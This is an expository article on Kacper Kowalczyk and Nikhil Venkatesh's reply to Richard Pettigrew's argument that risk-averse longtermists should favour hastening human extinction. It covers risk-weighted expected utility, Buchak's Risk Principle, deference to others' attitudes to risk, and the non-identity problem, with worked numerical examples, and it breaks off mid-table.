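# Kacper Kowalczyk on risk aversion, future people and human extinction

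## Kowalczyk and the argument he answers

Kacper Kowalczyk is a philosopher who works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will live and who they will be. He and Nikhil Venkatesh of the London School of Economics wrote *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply to an argument by Richard Pettigrew of the University of Bristol. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew argued that people who are averse to risk and accept the values behind much current concern for the distant future should prefer hastening human extinction to preventing it. He offered this as a challenge to longtermism and did not ask anyone to act on it.

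Kowalczyk took his doctorate at Oxford, where Ralf Bader and Teru Thomas supervised his thesis, *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020). It consists of six papers on personal identity, population ethics and value. Their common theme is that personal identity matters less to morality than most people suppose, and that it often makes no moral difference whether the benefit of a sacrifice goes to the person who made it or to someone else. The 2024 paper lists his affiliation as University College London. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, funded him while he was writing it.

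### Expected utility and a rival rule

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do, or are the most important. The usual argument for it is based on how many people could live in the future. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁹ more years of human life. Even a tiny increase in the probability of such a future would therefore do more good, on average, than almost anything a donor could do for people alive today.

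To get from those numbers to a decision, one needs a ranking of outcomes and also a rule for choosing when it is uncertain which outcome will come about. For the ranking, Pettigrew takes total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, counting present and future people equally. He uses a simple version in which welfare is human pleasure minus human pain. He grants all of this for the sake of argument. His quarrel is with the rule for choosing, which longtermists usually take from expected utility theory: choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. If u(o) is the utility of an outcome o, a number for how good it is, and p(o) is its probability, then the expected utility of an option is

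EU = Σ p(o) · u(o)

with the sum running over every outcome the option might have.

Pettigrew illustrates what this rule leaves out with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. Each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, so one species can count as one unit of utility. Leighton Moss then has an expected utility of 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so under expected utility theory she must go to Leighton Moss. Yet it seems sensible to take the 49 and avoid an even chance of seeing no new species. Her caution can't be explained by the hundredth bird pleasing her less than the first, because the example rules that out.

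Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, makes room for her choice. The economist John Quiggin published an early theory of this kind in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak developed the version that Pettigrew uses in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities: a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. The function is continuous, rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and represents a person's attitude to risk. As Kowalczyk and Venkatesh write the formula, with a change of letters,

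REU = Σ [r(p(≥o)) − r(p(>o))] · u(o)

where p(≥o) is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as o and p(>o) is the probability of getting something better. The difference between those two probabilities is just the probability of o. So if r(x) = x, the formula collapses into expected utility and the person is risk-neutral. If r(x) = x², the worse outcomes gain weight at the expense of the better ones, and the person is risk-averse. If r(x) = √x, the weight moves the other way and the person is risk-seeking.

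Shapwick Heath scores 49 for Sheila whatever her risk function, since she gets 49 in either case. At Leighton Moss, seeing 100 species has weight r(½) and seeing none has the remaining weight. With r(x) = x², Leighton Moss scores 0.25 × 100, or 25, so the safe reserve scores higher. It does so whenever r(½) is below 0.49, which is true even if Sheila is much less cautious, with r(x) = x^1.04.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak defends this freedom by distinguishing two goals that people pursue when they choose means to their ends. These are prudence, which is making sure that the bad scenarios are not too bad or too likely, and venturesomeness, which is making sure that the good scenarios are very good. She thinks no argument can show that one way of trading them off is uniquely correct, although some ways are unreasonable. For example, somebody who values success in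 music ten times as highly as success in law, and has a 98% chance of succeeding in music, would be overcautious to go to law school. She also points out that luck averages out over a long series of small gambles, so people with different risk functions will mostly choose alike. They choose differently in one-off decisions where the worst outcome is much worse than the others, such as decisions about climate policy or human extinction.

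### Buchak's Risk Principle

If reasonable people can differ about risk, somebody who chooses for another person has to decide whose attitude to use. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, they should use the other person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She thinks we should choose so that nobody could fault us, which means we may take a gamble on a stranger's behalf if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky, and not otherwise. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to arrive late because of the repair, even if it turns out that everybody would have preferred the risk.

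The principle concerns a choice for one individual, so Buchak needs further steps to reach climate policy. She argues that we do not know how future people will feel about risk, and that they are too distant from us for present people to be a representative sample. They also have not authorised us to decide for them, as voters authorise a government. So we should treat each of them as having the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. Future people are also at least as numerous as present people and stand to lose more from a disaster, so their preferences cannot count for less than ours. Buchak concludes that when a decision's largest effects fall on a large group of future people, the choice should be very risk-averse. She is thinking mainly of the next two hundred years or so, a much shorter period than Pettigrew considers.

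Buchak's example compares two policies. Under an "industrious" policy with no limit on emissions, there is a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, which has a utility of −10,000 for future people, and a 95% chance of no noticeable warming, which has a utility of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of six degrees of warming to 1%, but the other outcome then has a utility of 0. For future people, the industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and limiting emissions has one of −100, so a risk-neutral person would choose the industrious policy. With the risk-averse function r(x) = x^2.5, the scores become roughly −764 and −248, which favours limiting emissions. Present people, for whom six degrees of warming has a utility of only −1,000, do better under the industrious policy on either calculation. Buchak sides with future people because there are more of them and they have more at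 stake.

Buchak suggests, speculatively by her own account, that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The function x^2.5 gives roughly this weighting. She rejects considering only the worst case because that leaves no room for venturesomeness. She wants to replace the strong Precautionary Principle, which requires precautions whenever we cannot rule out serious harm, with a principle that also takes the cost of precautions into account.

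### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew applies the same decision theory to a donor with a large sum to give away. The donor can keep the money, which leaves the status quo in place, or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to reduce the risk of extinction and improve the prospects for happy future lives. The Quiet End Foundation works to bring about a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

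History can then go in four ways. In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years at a population of about ten billion, and the vast majority live lives of extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The long miserable future has the same length and population, but most people live in unremitting suffering, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy. In the extinction outcome, humanity dies out within a century, and people live mediocre lives until then. The fourth outcome is a broad middling category that covers everything else, including long futures of mixed quality and shorter, happier ones.

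One unit of utility is a year of human life at the very high level of happiness in the long happy future, so that future has a utility of 10¹⁹. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the long miserable future has a utility of −10¹⁹. The other two utilities are tiny next to 10¹⁹. The middling future gets 10¹¹, equivalent to ten years of a population of about the current size living at the highest level of happiness, and extinction gets 10⁴.

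| Future | Utility | Probability, status quo | Probability, Happy Future Fund | Probability, Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99999 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 0.9899899 | 0.9899999 | 0.9899799 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 0.01001 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99999 × 10⁻⁷ |

Pettigrew grants that the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Longtermists commonly make an assumption of this sort, on the ground that average human welfare has risen greatly over the past thousand years. Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, or one in a hundred thousand (in words, he once mistakenly writes one in ten thousand). The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already had. This last assumption is important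 because it means that the Happy Future Fund cannot make the long happy future more likely without also making the long miserable one more likely.

Under expected utility theory, that hardly matters. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the probability of the long happy future, which is worth about 1.01 billion units. It adds a hundredth as much to the probability of the long miserable future, which subtracts about 10 million units. The net gain is roughly a billion units, equivalent to a billion years of life at the highest level. Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around seven thousand years of life, and at a lower level. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses about a billion units.

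Now suppose that the donor is risk-averse, with r(x) = x^1.5. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is r(10⁻⁵), or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than a three-hundredth of its previous weight. The long miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is what remains after all the better outcomes have been weighted. This is 1 − r(1 − 10⁻⁷), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1.5 times its probability. Under expected utility theory, the happy future had a hundred times the weight of the miserable one. It now has about a fifth of the miserable future's weight, and since the two utilities are equal and opposite, the miserable future outweighs the happy one.

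The effect on the value of a donation to the Happy Future Fund, compared with the status quo, is as follows.

| Contribution of each future (millions of units) | Expected utility | REU with r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling | +1 | +1.5 |
| Extinction | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

For the Quiet End Foundation, the signs change and the sizes stay nearly the same, so it comes out ahead of the status quo by about 8.9 million units, and the Happy Future Fund comes last. With this risk function, the status quo itself scores about −1.1 × 10¹², whereas certain extinction would score 10⁴. For such a donor, humanity's future is a bad gamble, and any shift of probability towards extinction is a slight improvement.

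The donor isn't unusually risk-averse either. With the same function, Sheila would value her even chance of 100 species the same as about 35 for certain. She would give the worse half of the possibilities less than twice the weight of the better half, which is well within Buchak's suggested limit. The model's ranking flips once the exponent passes about 1.41.

The reversal requires the best future to be very improbable, as well as risk aversion and the possibility of a terrible future. A convex risk function such as x^1.5 cuts the weight of the best outcome most severely when that outcome is very improbable, and Pettigrew sets the probability of the long happy future at one in a hundred thousand. If that probability were instead one in ten, with the long miserable future still a hundred times less likely, the same donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew varies several of the model's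 other assumptions and finds the result fairly stable under most of the changes.

### Two conclusions, and three steps

Pettigrew draws two conclusions from the model. They differ over whose attitude to risk belongs in the formula.

In the argument for his more modest conclusion, each donor combines the moral utilities with their own risk function, provided it is reasonable. Risk-averse people then morally ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation, while risk-neutral people still ought to give to the Happy Future Fund.

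Pettigrew's bolder conclusion is that everybody ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation, even people who do not mind risk at all. Here donors set aside their own attitudes to risk and use an aggregate of the attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, with extra weight for the more risk-averse. Pettigrew gets this from an amended form of Buchak's principle, which he supports with a case about roped hikers. He cites studies showing that most people are risk-averse and expects that to remain true, but he does not show that the aggregate would be risk-averse enough to support the bolder conclusion. He claims only to have made that conclusion plausible.

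Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to infer from this. Many readers will take the result as a reductio, a proof that one of the starting assumptions must be false because it leads to something absurd. The false assumption might be total utilitarianism, or the consequentialist idea that acting rightly means promoting the best outcomes. In the 2024 version he goes slightly further and says that both conclusions seem wrong to him, though he cannot find where the reasoning fails.

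Kowalczyk and Venkatesh restate the argument in three steps:

1. More than one attitude to risk is permissible, so we should take account of the attitudes of everyone our action will affect, and in some way give more weight to the more risk-averse.
2. When an action affects large numbers of future people, who might be risk-averse, our own attitude should therefore be significantly risk-averse.
3. In such cases we should therefore support strong precautionary action.

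This covers both Buchak on the climate and Pettigrew on extinction, and it treats working to hasten the end of humanity as the extreme case of precaution. It follows the route to Pettigrew's bolder conclusion. A donor who is personally risk-averse, and who thinks it proper to act on that, can skip the first two steps and go straight to the third. Objections to counting other people's attitudes, or those of people who do not yet exist, would not affect that donor's reasoning. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recognise this, and they intend their objection to the third step to hold even if significant risk aversion is justified.

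### The exchange from 2022 to 2024

Pettigrew released the first version of his paper in January 2022, as *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). It had the same two charities and four futures but different numbers. The Happy Future Fund raised the probability of the long miserable future by a third as much as it raised that of the long happy one. In the August 2022 draft, which has the new title and the figures given above, it raises the probability of the long miserable future by only a hundredth as much. This change makes the model considerably more favourable to the longtermist, but the ranking still reverses.

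Both versions belong to the working-paper series of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Pettigrew's post was at Bristol. Andreas Mogensen's *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future* appeared in the same series later in 2022. His University of Oxford page lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at the institute, and as its Assistant Director for philosophy, from 2019.

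*The Monist* printed Pettigrew's final version and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply consecutively in its April 2024 issue. Pettigrew kept the utilities and probabilities of the August draft but changed some of the examples. Sheila is now a philanthropist choosing between 49 extra happy lives for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew also replaced the hikers with the host of a party during the COVID-19 pandemic, who must choose between better air filters and better food. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh discuss the hikers example from the January 2022 version.

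## Whether other people's attitudes to risk should count

The argument begins with the claim that we should take account of the attitudes to risk of everyone we affect, and give more weight to the more risk-averse. Pettigrew supports this with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader comes to a section that is dangerous to climb and nearly impossible to climb back down. If she falls there, she will pull the whole group down and everyone will suffer serious injuries. The weather is changing, so she must decide before she can consult the others. She has climbed with them for years and knows that they agree about how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad it would be to get hurt, and how likely each is. But their attitudes to risk differ, so five of them would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He infers that when a choice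 could seriously harm people, the preferences of the more risk-averse among them should count for more.

Under Buchak's original Risk Principle, when we choose for someone else, we should assume they have the most risk-averse reasonable attitude unless we know that they have a different one. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. Suppose there is one chance in a million that an acquaintance would refuse a certain risk. You don't quite know that they would accept it, so the principle forbids you to take it for them. If they would in fact have refused, he says, they would disagree with your choice but could hardly fault you for relying on such strong evidence. A similar rule for groups would let the most cautious reasonable citizen veto nuclear power, yet it seems permissible for a government to build nuclear power stations if the vast majority think the benefits outweigh the dangers.

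His amended principle therefore replaces the default with a weighting. When choosing for one person, we combine the attitudes they might have, weighting each by how likely it is and giving extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. When choosing for a group, we combine its members' attitudes, again giving extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. If we do not know which group our choice will affect, we work out a combined attitude for each possible group and then combine those. This applies only where somebody might be harmed. If you are choosing a holiday for yourself and a cautious friend, you may pick Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which will certainly be very good, because even the worse outcome in Bucharest is a good holiday.

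Pettigrew does not say how much extra weight the risk-averse should get. As an illustration of how to combine attitudes, he suggests a weighted average of people's risk functions,

r_G = λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for the more risk-averse. The size of the extra weight can decide the case. Suppose that the summit has a utility of 1, injury 0 and turning back 0.85, and that the chance of reaching the summit safely is 90%. Five risk-neutral hikers would value going on at 0.9. Three with r(x) = x² would value it at 0.81 and prefer to turn back. If all eight count equally, going on scores about 0.87 and the leader should continue. She should turn back only if each cautious hiker counts slightly more than twice as much as each of the others.

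This way of combining attitudes also creates a problem for Pettigrew's bolder conclusion, that everybody ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation. An option's REU under an average of risk functions is the average of its REUs under each of them. In his model, a donation to the Happy Future Fund gains about 1,001 million units on a risk-neutral calculation and loses only about 9 million with r(x) = x^1.5. So if risk-neutral people had just 1% of the total weight, the average would favour the Happy Future Fund. Even if everyone else had r(x) = x^2.5, which is about as cautious as Buchak thinks reasonable, risk-neutral people would need only a little over 2%. Pettigrew's conclusion would therefore require risk-averse people to have nearly all the weight, whereas the studies he cites suggest only that most people are risk-averse. Another method, such as taking the median attitude, might support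 his conclusion, but he does not propose one.

### Ann and Bob

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. On Buchak's account, a person's attitude to risk is their own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. If it is only that, and does not reflect what is in the person's best interest, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to it in decisions that affect the person's interests. They allow a possible exception for legal proxies and elected representatives, but this would not cover a philanthropist deciding between charities.

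Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that if people's attitudes to risk do reflect what is in their best interest, we have to give up some other plausible principle. Their example adapts a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people turn down a small risk of getting nothing when they could have a certain benefit, but accept a similar risk for a larger prize when they will probably get nothing anyway. Expected utility theory cannot easily accommodate this combination, but REU allows it.

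Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, both choose in this way, and a policy-maker must decide between two policies that affect nobody else. A small benefit has a utility of 1, a large one has a utility of 5, and both people have r(x) = x². The policies are as follows.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First policy: Bob | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
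| First policy: total | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0005 |
| Second policy: Ann | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9805 |
| Second policy: Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Second policy: total | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0005 |

Ann's score for the second policy, for example, is 0.99² × 1 for the chance of getting at least the small benefit, plus 0.01² × 4 for the chance of getting the large one instead. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. Yet the policies differ only in who gets which benefit. Under both, one person gets the large benefit and the other gets the small one in the first state, while in the other two states one person gets the small benefit and the other gets nothing. The total benefit in each state is therefore the same under both policies.

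The conflict depends on risk aversion. If Ann and Bob were risk-neutral, Ann would prefer the second policy, by 1.03 to 1, and Bob would prefer the first, by 0.05 to 0.02. Her loss under the first policy would equal his gain, and they would have no shared preference that conflicted with the equal totals.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that four principles cannot all be true:

1. People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
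2. Those preferences are risk-averse in a way that REU allows.
3. If everyone affected has a better prospect under one policy than under another, the first policy is better (ex ante Pareto).
4. Two policies are equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits, whoever receives them (outcome impartiality).

They think the most promising option is to reject the first, at least if REU is the right account of rational preference. It may still be rational for Ann to prefer the sure thing, but her preference doesn't show that the sure thing is better for her, so it no longer gives a policy-maker who cares about her interests a reason to follow it.

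One could reject outcome impartiality instead. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge a rival principle, prospect impartiality, which says that two policies are equally good if they produce the same pattern of individual prospects. Under the first policy, Ann and Bob's prospects are a certain small benefit and a 1% chance of a large one. Nobody has either prospect under the second policy, so prospect impartiality does not require the two policies to be equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that both kinds of impartiality are plausible and logically compatible, so assuming one does not beg the question against people attracted to the other. That reply is fair, but it gives someone who accepts only prospect impartiality no reason to accept outcome impartiality.

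Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a better argument, which involves a third person who would bear some burden if the policy-maker chose the first policy. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that burden to the third person when the policy only changes which of two people gets which benefit. A defender of the first principle might answer that Ann and Bob would both ask for the change. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that one can reasonably reject their argument, and claim only that it has considerable intuitive plausibility.

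Their solution keeps ex ante Pareto, which Kowalczyk has also explored in work on justifying choices to each individual. *People in Suitcases* (2022) is about deontological constraints, which are moral rules against harming people even for a good cause. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* describes the case behind the title. One person is above a track and two are on it, all hidden in suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Pushing the person above off would save the two below, and would lower everybody's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Some deontologists would allow this because it is in everyone's interest. Kowalczyk argues that their view runs into serious problems when someone has to make several decisions over time, and that we should move towards consequentialism. In his thesis, which included the paper as a chapter, he suggests that consequentialism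 can respect persons better than deontology can.

*Opaque Options* (2024), written with Aidan Penn, is about permissions to do less than the best, such as a permission to save your own leg instead of a stranger's life. You and the stranger are on different islands and need the same dose of medicine. A ship is taking it to the nearer island, but because of fog nobody knows which of you is there. Whichever island you are on, the permission seems to let you redirect the ship to the farther one. But this would delay the medicine and worsen both your prospects. Kowalczyk and Penn argue that such permissions are hard to reconcile with the ideal of justifying a choice to each individual.

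### Extra weight for the risk-averse

Even if other people's attitudes should count, it doesn't follow that cautious ones should count for more. Someone we choose for could complain that we took too many risks or too few. Buchak and Pettigrew both treat the first complaint as more serious, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call an unprincipled asymmetry. Buchak admits that she does not know why the asymmetry exists, but she defends it as fitting our considered practice, as in her case of the carpool driver with broken seatbelts. She also contrasts risk with taste. If you are buying ice cream for a friend, a vague memory that they once chose vanilla is reason enough to buy vanilla, because there is no default flavour. She thinks caution is the default for risk, and we need a strong reason to depart from it.

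Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention two ways of taking account of people's attitudes that are more even-handed. One is to use the average of all reasonable attitudes, and the other is to rank one option above another only if it ranks higher on every reasonable attitude. Neither would help Pettigrew. An average of risk functions would favour the Happy Future Fund in his model if it gave risk-neutral people more than a very small weight. The unanimity rule would not rank the two charities at all, since risk-neutral and moderately risk-averse people rank them in opposite orders.

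The case for the asymmetry therefore depends on intuitions about examples such as the hikers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will think the leader should turn back, but they explain this by a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who have not consented. They claim only that this duty is a more natural explanation of the intuition, not that we have it. If this explanation is right, the example is no evidence that we should give extra weight to the risk-averse.

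They offer two further cases in support. In one, a patient agrees to a risky medical procedure that is beneficial in expectation, and the doctor does not know the patient's attitude to risk. Most people would probably say that the doctor may go ahead. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it, because the patient might well be risk-averse, whereas a duty to avoid unconsented harm permits it. The case is weaker than it looks, because a patient who understands the odds and agrees has given good evidence of being willing to take that risk, and Pettigrew's principle takes evidence into account. Buchak says that consent could take the place of knowledge in her version of the principle.

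The other case is giving somebody a raffle ticket instead of its equivalent in cash, which seems permissible even if you do not know how they feel about risk. This counts against Buchak's original principle, which applies whether or not anybody could be harmed. Pettigrew's restriction to harmful outcomes already handles the case, since being given a losing ticket makes nobody worse off. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recognise this, but still object that if the principle has to refer to harm anyway, it is more natural to appeal directly to avoiding harm.

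Their own explanation faces a similar difficulty. Suppose the leader cannot ask her companions but knows that they would all want to go on. Pettigrew's principle lets her continue, which seems right. A duty to avoid unconsented harm would make her turn back, unless it is enough that they would consent if asked. But if that is enough, their attitudes to risk matter after all, because those attitudes determine what they would consent to.

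Buchak (2026) has since taken a more systematic approach. In the abstract of a July 2026 conference talk, she argues that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. From this she derives a general form for principles about taking risks for others, which applies whether or not their attitudes to risk are known. She says that the form can be filled in several ways and that she prefers one, but she does not specify it in the abstract. The connection might supply the missing reason for the asymmetry, if giving extra weight to worse outcomes is like giving priority to people who are worse off. There was a hint of this in her 2019 paper, where she noted that her limit on reasonable caution, caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities, roughly matches the extra weight that people gave to the worse-off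 half of a group in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes.

### Respect and consequentialism

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh look mainly to people's interests for a reason to defer to their attitudes to risk. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a different reason in respect for people's authority over their own lives. If I choose for you using my attitude to risk instead of yours, I substitute my judgement for yours in a matter that concerns your welfare. This is a large part of what is wrong with paternalism, and it remains wrong even if I think your attitude is as reasonable as mine. So deference could make sense even if attitudes to risk do not reflect people's interests. But Mogensen argues that a consequentialist, who holds that only the value of outcomes determines what we ought to do, cannot use this reason.

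His example has the same structure as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's table. Afryea and Beom-seok are both risk-averse, and their prizes depend on which of 100 tickets comes up. Gamble F gives Afryea a million dollars whatever happens, and gives Beom-seok five million if one of ten particular tickets comes up. Under gamble E, Afryea gets five million on those ten tickets, nothing on one other ticket and a million on the remaining 89. Beom-seok gets a million on the same ten tickets and on the one that gives Afryea nothing. Both prefer F, but the two gambles produce the same total welfare whichever ticket comes up.

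There are two ways to apply REU to such a choice, and they give different answers. One is to calculate each person's REU and add up the results, which for Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's Ann and Bob gives 1.0005 for the first policy and 0.9809 for the second. The other is to add up everybody's welfare in each state and calculate the REU of the totals, which gives 1.0005 for both policies. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes favours starting with each person, because the Risk Principle was meant to avoid risks that somebody could reasonably reject, and both Afryea and Beom-seok would choose F for themselves. A consequentialist has to be indifferent, because F never produces a better outcome than E. Pettigrew's argument starts with the totals, so it applies a principle justified by respect for each person in a way that can override what every one of them prefers.

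Pettigrew had already discussed unanimous preferences in 2022, using a different pair of people whom he also called Ann and Bob. His Ann is risk-neutral and his Bob is slightly risk-averse, with r(x) = x^1.4. Under option A, Ann gets 12 if a coin lands heads and −8 if it lands tails, while Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces the coin toss and Ann gets 1 for certain. Ann prefers A because the toss is worth 2 to her, and Bob prefers A because the toss is worth about −0.42 to him. But B produces one more unit of total welfare however the coin lands, so any plausible decision theory that aims at total welfare will choose B. Pettigrew concludes that REU is not the only theory that goes against unanimous preferences. He attributes the conflict to differences in people's attitudes to risk, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude. Mogensen claims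 only that a requirement to respect people's attitudes to risk cannot permit overriding a unanimous preference in a case like this one, not that overriding one is always wrong.

Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He argues that utilitarianism tells us which ends to pursue but not how to pursue them when we are uncertain. Suppose Asa and Bea have the same evidence but reasonably disagree about how likely the stock market is to rise. A utilitarian choosing on their behalf needs a probability, and considerations of total welfare do not supply one. The utilitarian could naturally use a probability that can be justified to both of them, and doing so would not add anything to the value of the outcomes. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of attitudes to risk. We must justify our choice of risk function to people, but we don't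 have to justify the act separately. If Asa and Bea complain that we chose an option they both disliked, we can reply that each of them was considering their own welfare, while we were considering the total.

Mogensen is not persuaded. If reason does not single out one risk function for pursuing the good, he says, a consequentialist should conclude that nothing does. A duty to use a function that suits the people affected must have some other source, such as respect. He doubts that Pettigrew's reply would satisfy a plausible ideal of respect. Somebody who chose E could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that it maximised the REU of total welfare according to the risk function they share. But that is equally true of F, and it would be true of both gambles whatever their risk function was, so this justification does not depend on their attitudes to risk.

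Pettigrew could accept a mixed view, on which total welfare determines what is good and respect for persons determines which risk function to use. But his argument would then be weaker against the longtermists he is addressing. Those who care only about promoting the good have no reason to replace their own attitude to risk with other people's, so they can reject his bolder conclusion. This doesn't affect his more modest conclusion, which relies only on the donor's own attitude.

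## Whether future people's attitudes to risk can guide a choice

Even if we ought to defer to the attitudes of the people we affect, our choices about the future also help to determine who those people will be. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) points out that if your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, any child they had would have grown from a different pair of cells and would not have been you. A policy that changes the details of people's lives also changes whom they marry and when they have children, and these effects spread. Parfit thinks it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

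The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with some choices that seem wrong when those choices also affect who will exist. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, though the child's life is still worth living. It seems that she should have waited, but waiting would not have been better for this child, who would never have existed. Similarly, a community might use up its resources and live slightly better for two centuries, but leave later generations with a much lower quality of life for many centuries after that. If those later people have lives worth living and would not have existed under a policy of conservation, the community's choice was not worse for any of them.

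Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This explains why the girl should have waited, without implying that she harmed anyone. But it does not cover choices that affect how many people will live, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* still counts the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

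### Earlier or later

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a choice can also determine which attitudes to risk will exist. In their example "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in your stable thirties. The first, whom they call the timid child, is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up seeking stability and so be risk-averse. The second, the bold child, is certain to have a merely satisfied life but will grow up despising stability and so be risk-seeking.

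They give no numbers. As an illustration, let a happy life have a utility of 10, an unhappy one −10 and a satisfied one 1, and let the timid child have r(x) = x² and the bold child r(x) = √x. Under the timid child's attitude to risk, the even chance of happiness or unhappiness is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10, or −5. Under the bold child's, it is worth about 0.707 × 10 − 0.293 × 10, or 4.1. The satisfied life is certain, so it is worth 1 under either attitude.

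If you have the timid child, the only person affected would, given their attitude to risk, rank the gamble below the satisfied life, so you should have waited. If you wait, the only person affected would rank the gamble higher, so you should have had the timid child. Parfit's suggestion about equal numbers cannot settle this because it compares outcomes. Having a child earlier turns out better if the child is happy and worse if the child is unhappy, and we need some attitude to risk to weigh these possibilities.

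Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find this puzzling for three reasons:

1. Which option is right depends on which one you will choose, so the view cannot guide you.
2. Whatever you choose will be wrong, so you face a moral dilemma that you cannot avoid.
3. It is wrong to have a child who is certain to have a satisfied life, simply because that child will like risk.

Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, explains why a theory with the first feature can't help you decide what to do. You would have to know whether you were going to take an option before you could find out whether it was right. But if you believe you will take it, you have nothing left to decide, and if you believe you won't, it is no longer a serious possibility for you. The third reason is closest to Parfit's problem. The bold child might say that you should have taken the gamble, but only the timid child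 could have faced it, because the bold child would not have existed if you had taken it.

### Judging each option by the attitudes it creates

A similar puzzle arises when a choice changes what somebody wants. Pettigrew himself has discussed an example in which you hope to write the great American novel. If you write it, you will be satisfied with your life, but your literary standards will become so high that you wish you had never written it. If you don't write it, you will be unsatisfied and wish you had. The usual solution, from Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), is to judge each life only by the desires the person would have while living it, and to ignore how they would have felt about it if they had lived a different life. You should therefore write the novel, because you will be more satisfied if you do.

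Applied to risk, the rule would be to judge each option by the attitudes people will have if you take it. Each child's attitude then applies only to that child's own prospects. With the numbers above, you should wait, since the bold child's prospect is worth 1 and the timid child's is worth −5. If the timid child had a 90% chance of happiness, that prospect would be worth 6.2 and you should have the timid child. In both cases, the answer no longer depends on what you are going to do.

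Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject this repair because of a second example, "City or Suburb?". Your own life will be turbulent wherever you live, and any child you have is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Before conceiving, you can settle in a quiet suburb, where the child will grow up risk-averse, or in a hectic city centre, where the child will grow up risk-seeking. The suburb is a slightly more pleasant place to grow up. Suppose this adds one unit to each outcome, so a child gets 11 or −9 in the suburb and 10 or −10 in the city.

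| Attitude used | Suburb (11 or −9) | City (10 or −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Timid child, r(x) = x² | −4 | −5 |
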